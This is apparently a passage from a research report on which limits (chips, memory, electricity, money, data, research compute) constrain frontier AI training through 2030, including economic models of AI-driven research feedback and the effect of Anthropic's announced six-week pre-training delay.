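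Companies can also shorten the wait. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, and a developer can apply for permits before it has the money to build. Epoch AI accepts that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months. It also points out that the argument applies to a company's total compute, so training runs can keep growing fivefold for another year or two if companies give them a larger share of their chips.

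### When the money runs out

Vladimir Nesov's forecast of a slowdown depends on cost. In *Slowdown After 2028*, he estimates what the largest training systems cost in 2024 and 2026 and extends the trend:

| Year | Cost of the largest system | Training run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $22–28 billion | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | $140 billion | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2030 | $770 billion | About 6 × 10^29 |

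Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible, but doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable. If spending stopped growing, the largest systems would improve only as fast as chips improve per dollar, about 1.4 times a year instead of 3.55. Nesov expects computing power for training to grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

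The difference by 2030 is much smaller. Two years of growth at 1.4 times a year would bring the largest run from 5 × 10^28 to about 10^29 FLOP, half of Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. Nesov's argument is mainly about the 2030s, and it matters most if general AI needs far more compute than companies can buy by 2030.

One reader replied that chipmakers would accept lower profit margins once investment slowed, and that factories would keep expanding. The reader expected growth of about 1.56 times a year. At that rate, a 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22, still a severe slowdown compared with the six years from 2022 to 2028.

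At Nesov's price of about $55,000 for each Blackwell chip, including its share of the data centre, the 11.6 million GB200s needed for the example run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $640 billion in 2026. At the $40–50 billion per gigawatt from the section on electricity, the total would be about $1 trillion. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same computing power would cost $170–260 billion in 2030, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure of $200 billion.

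The run would occupy the chips for only 100 days. If the chips last four years, that is 7% of their working life, or $14 billion of a $200 billion investment. Companies can use the remaining 93% for research or serving customers. Whether they can afford the largest training runs therefore depends less on the cost of training than on whether they can find profitable work for the chips the rest of the time.

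Suppliers may be counting the same buyers more than once. Duprey (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors Betting on Endless AI* that Altman warned of this at a Semafor event on 16 November 2026. According to Fakti.bg, he said that several chipmakers were planning production assuming that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others would buy enormous amounts, even though these companies can build data centres only so fast. He added that supply was still short of demand for now.

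Suppose a laboratory wants 6 GW of chips and talks to three suppliers, each of which expects to sell it 4 GW. Together they will build enough factories to supply 12 GW. C.C. Wei has described a similar problem among TSMC's customers, who may all be planning to win the same users. If both problems are real, demand for chips could be overestimated at two stages of the supply chain.

Too many factories would at first make chips cheaper and easier to get. They would harm AI progress later if chipmakers lost money and stopped expanding, as memory makers did after the 2023 glut. Altman's company buys chips and would gain from a glut, but his warning gives suppliers a reason to build less. His warning is therefore more credible than an executive's claim that his own product is scarce.

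In late 2026, lack of money was already limiting some weaker companies, but the industry as a whole still wanted more chips than it could get. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, had $846 million in interest costs in the third quarter. The net debt of IREN, a smaller competitor, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion. Nvidia's shares fell by 29% in the month before Altman spoke. Companies that Nvidia has invested in may provide about a quarter of its revenue in 2027. But Micron had already sold more than three quarters of its output for the 2027 financial year.

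### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

If AI systems can do AI research, the better methods they find might keep progress going even when chips, power or money run short. Some researchers think this could lead to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves faster and faster on the same hardware.

The dispute is about how far research labour can replace research compute. More researchers, human or AI, can choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But they eventually have to test their ideas on large models, which takes a lot of compute however good they are.

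Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this equation for the speed at which methods improve:

speed of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of the methods, and θ is a constant. F is the research effort that labour and compute produce together under the substitution formula given earlier. The exponent φ measures whether ideas become easier or harder to find as methods improve, and λ is less than 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, so research labour grows with A.

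With hardware fixed, whether progress keeps speeding up depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. The last column assumes, for illustration, that φ is 0.3, λ is 0.8 and compute has a weight γ of 0.5 in the formula:

| Value of σ | Condition for explosive growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.3, so no |
| Exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ) × λ > 1 | 0.7, so no |
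| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1, so yes |

When σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then become explosive only if φ were above 1, but in that case even a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. When σ is above 1, labour can replace compute without limit, and an explosion is possible if ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

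To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion to be possible.

But the models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. If the price of compute halves while an experiment needs ten times as much of it, the experiment costs five times as much. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the scale of the leading models instead of raw compute, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

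The data are too limited to show which version is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The staff figures don't separate researchers from salespeople, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on large experiments could be badly wrong. The second version seems closer to how AI research works, because many ideas that look good in small models fail in large ones. But careful researchers can learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones, and AI may become better at this than people.

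*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes running more automated researchers on each chip from enabling them to do more kinds of research. If people still have to do some essential tasks, adding automated researchers helps less and less, while AI that can take over those tasks removes this limit. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether automated researchers could make up for those shortages.

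### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues, whose group includes Whitfill and Wu, try to measure the feedback without first settling the value of σ. AI progress keeps accelerating by itself in their model if this product is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of better methods on AI ability

One estimate puts the return to research at about 1, because methods have improved about threefold a year while research effort has also tripled. The effect of better methods on ability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 10% improvement in efficiency adds about 0.6 points to a model's score, which gives this effect a value of 6.5. Progress then becomes self-sustaining if the effect of ability on research productivity exceeds 1/6.5, or 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index raises productivity by more than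 15%.

Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025 when its engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%.

At 9%, AI still speeds up research a good deal. A 1% improvement in methods would lead to further improvements of about 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The effect fades unless somebody adds more chips, people or data.

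The threshold depends heavily on how fast methods improve. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, while research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort may be growing faster than it used to, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

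Even above the threshold, acceleration could be temporary. AI might quickly improve the parts of research that are easy to check, such as making programs run faster, after which further progress would have to wait for large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test this by randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

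In a 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and better methods, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave 8%. AI coding agents have become much more useful since then, so both figures may now be too low. Still, the best available estimates don't justify a forecast that relies on AI systems doing research to make up for a shortage of chips.

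### Why a six-week delay might cost only days

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and gave a median estimate that dangerous AI capabilities would arrive 2 to 3 days later, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks.

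The figures differ so much because they measure different things. Six weeks is the delay to one activity at one company. Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and can use its chips to run experiments or serve customers until January. The methods will also improve during the delay, so the resulting model may be better than if the run had started in December. Meanwhile, other companies can carry on, and one of them might reach a dangerous capability first.

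A rough calculation, much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, gives a similar result. Final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training budget in 2024. If Anthropic's share is similar and progress depends on each part of the budget in proportion to its size, delaying that tenth by six weeks sets Anthropic back about four days. If there is also only an even chance that Anthropic would have reached the dangerous capability first, the expected delay for the world is about two days.

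Compute still matters. Anthropic changed when it would use its chips for one purpose but kept all of them. Losing the chips would also stop the experiments that improve later models. The effect could take years to appear, because companies would have a backlog of ideas and existing chips to test them on. One reader of *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies stopped adding both compute and staff.

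Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. This rule affects the feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model more directly, because it would delay each AI generation's help in building the next by two weeks. The delay would matter more if the feedback were strong and new generations came every few months.

### Which limits bind, and when

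A limit binds when it stops the leading developers from doing more even though their other inputs would allow it. Forecasters agree most about chips in 2026 and least about money and electricity after 2028.

| Limit | December 2026 | By 2028 | By 2030 | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes | Yes, though the gap may narrow | Possibly, for runs above 10^29 FLOP | TSMC to 2028; Epoch AI for 2030 |
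| Memory | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | IDC and SK Hynix, reported by Infobae |
| Electricity | At some sites | Yes, in the United States | Probably the first limit, for runs above 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP | Amazon's emails for 2026; Morgan Stanley for 2028; Epoch AI for 2030 |
| Data | No | About an even chance that human text runs out | Probably not, if images and synthetic data help | Villalobos and colleagues for 2028; Epoch AI for 2030 |
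| Moving data between chips | No | Makes the largest runs less efficient | Not below 3 × 10^30 FLOP | Epoch AI |
| Money | For some indebted companies | Borderline, at $140 billion for one system | Yes, unless AI earns far more; Epoch AI expects investment to continue | Fakti.bg for 2026; *Slowdown After 2028* and Epoch AI for later years |
| Compute for research | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Whitfill and Wu, whose two estimates disagree |
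| Architecture | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Epoch AI, which gives no date for general AI |
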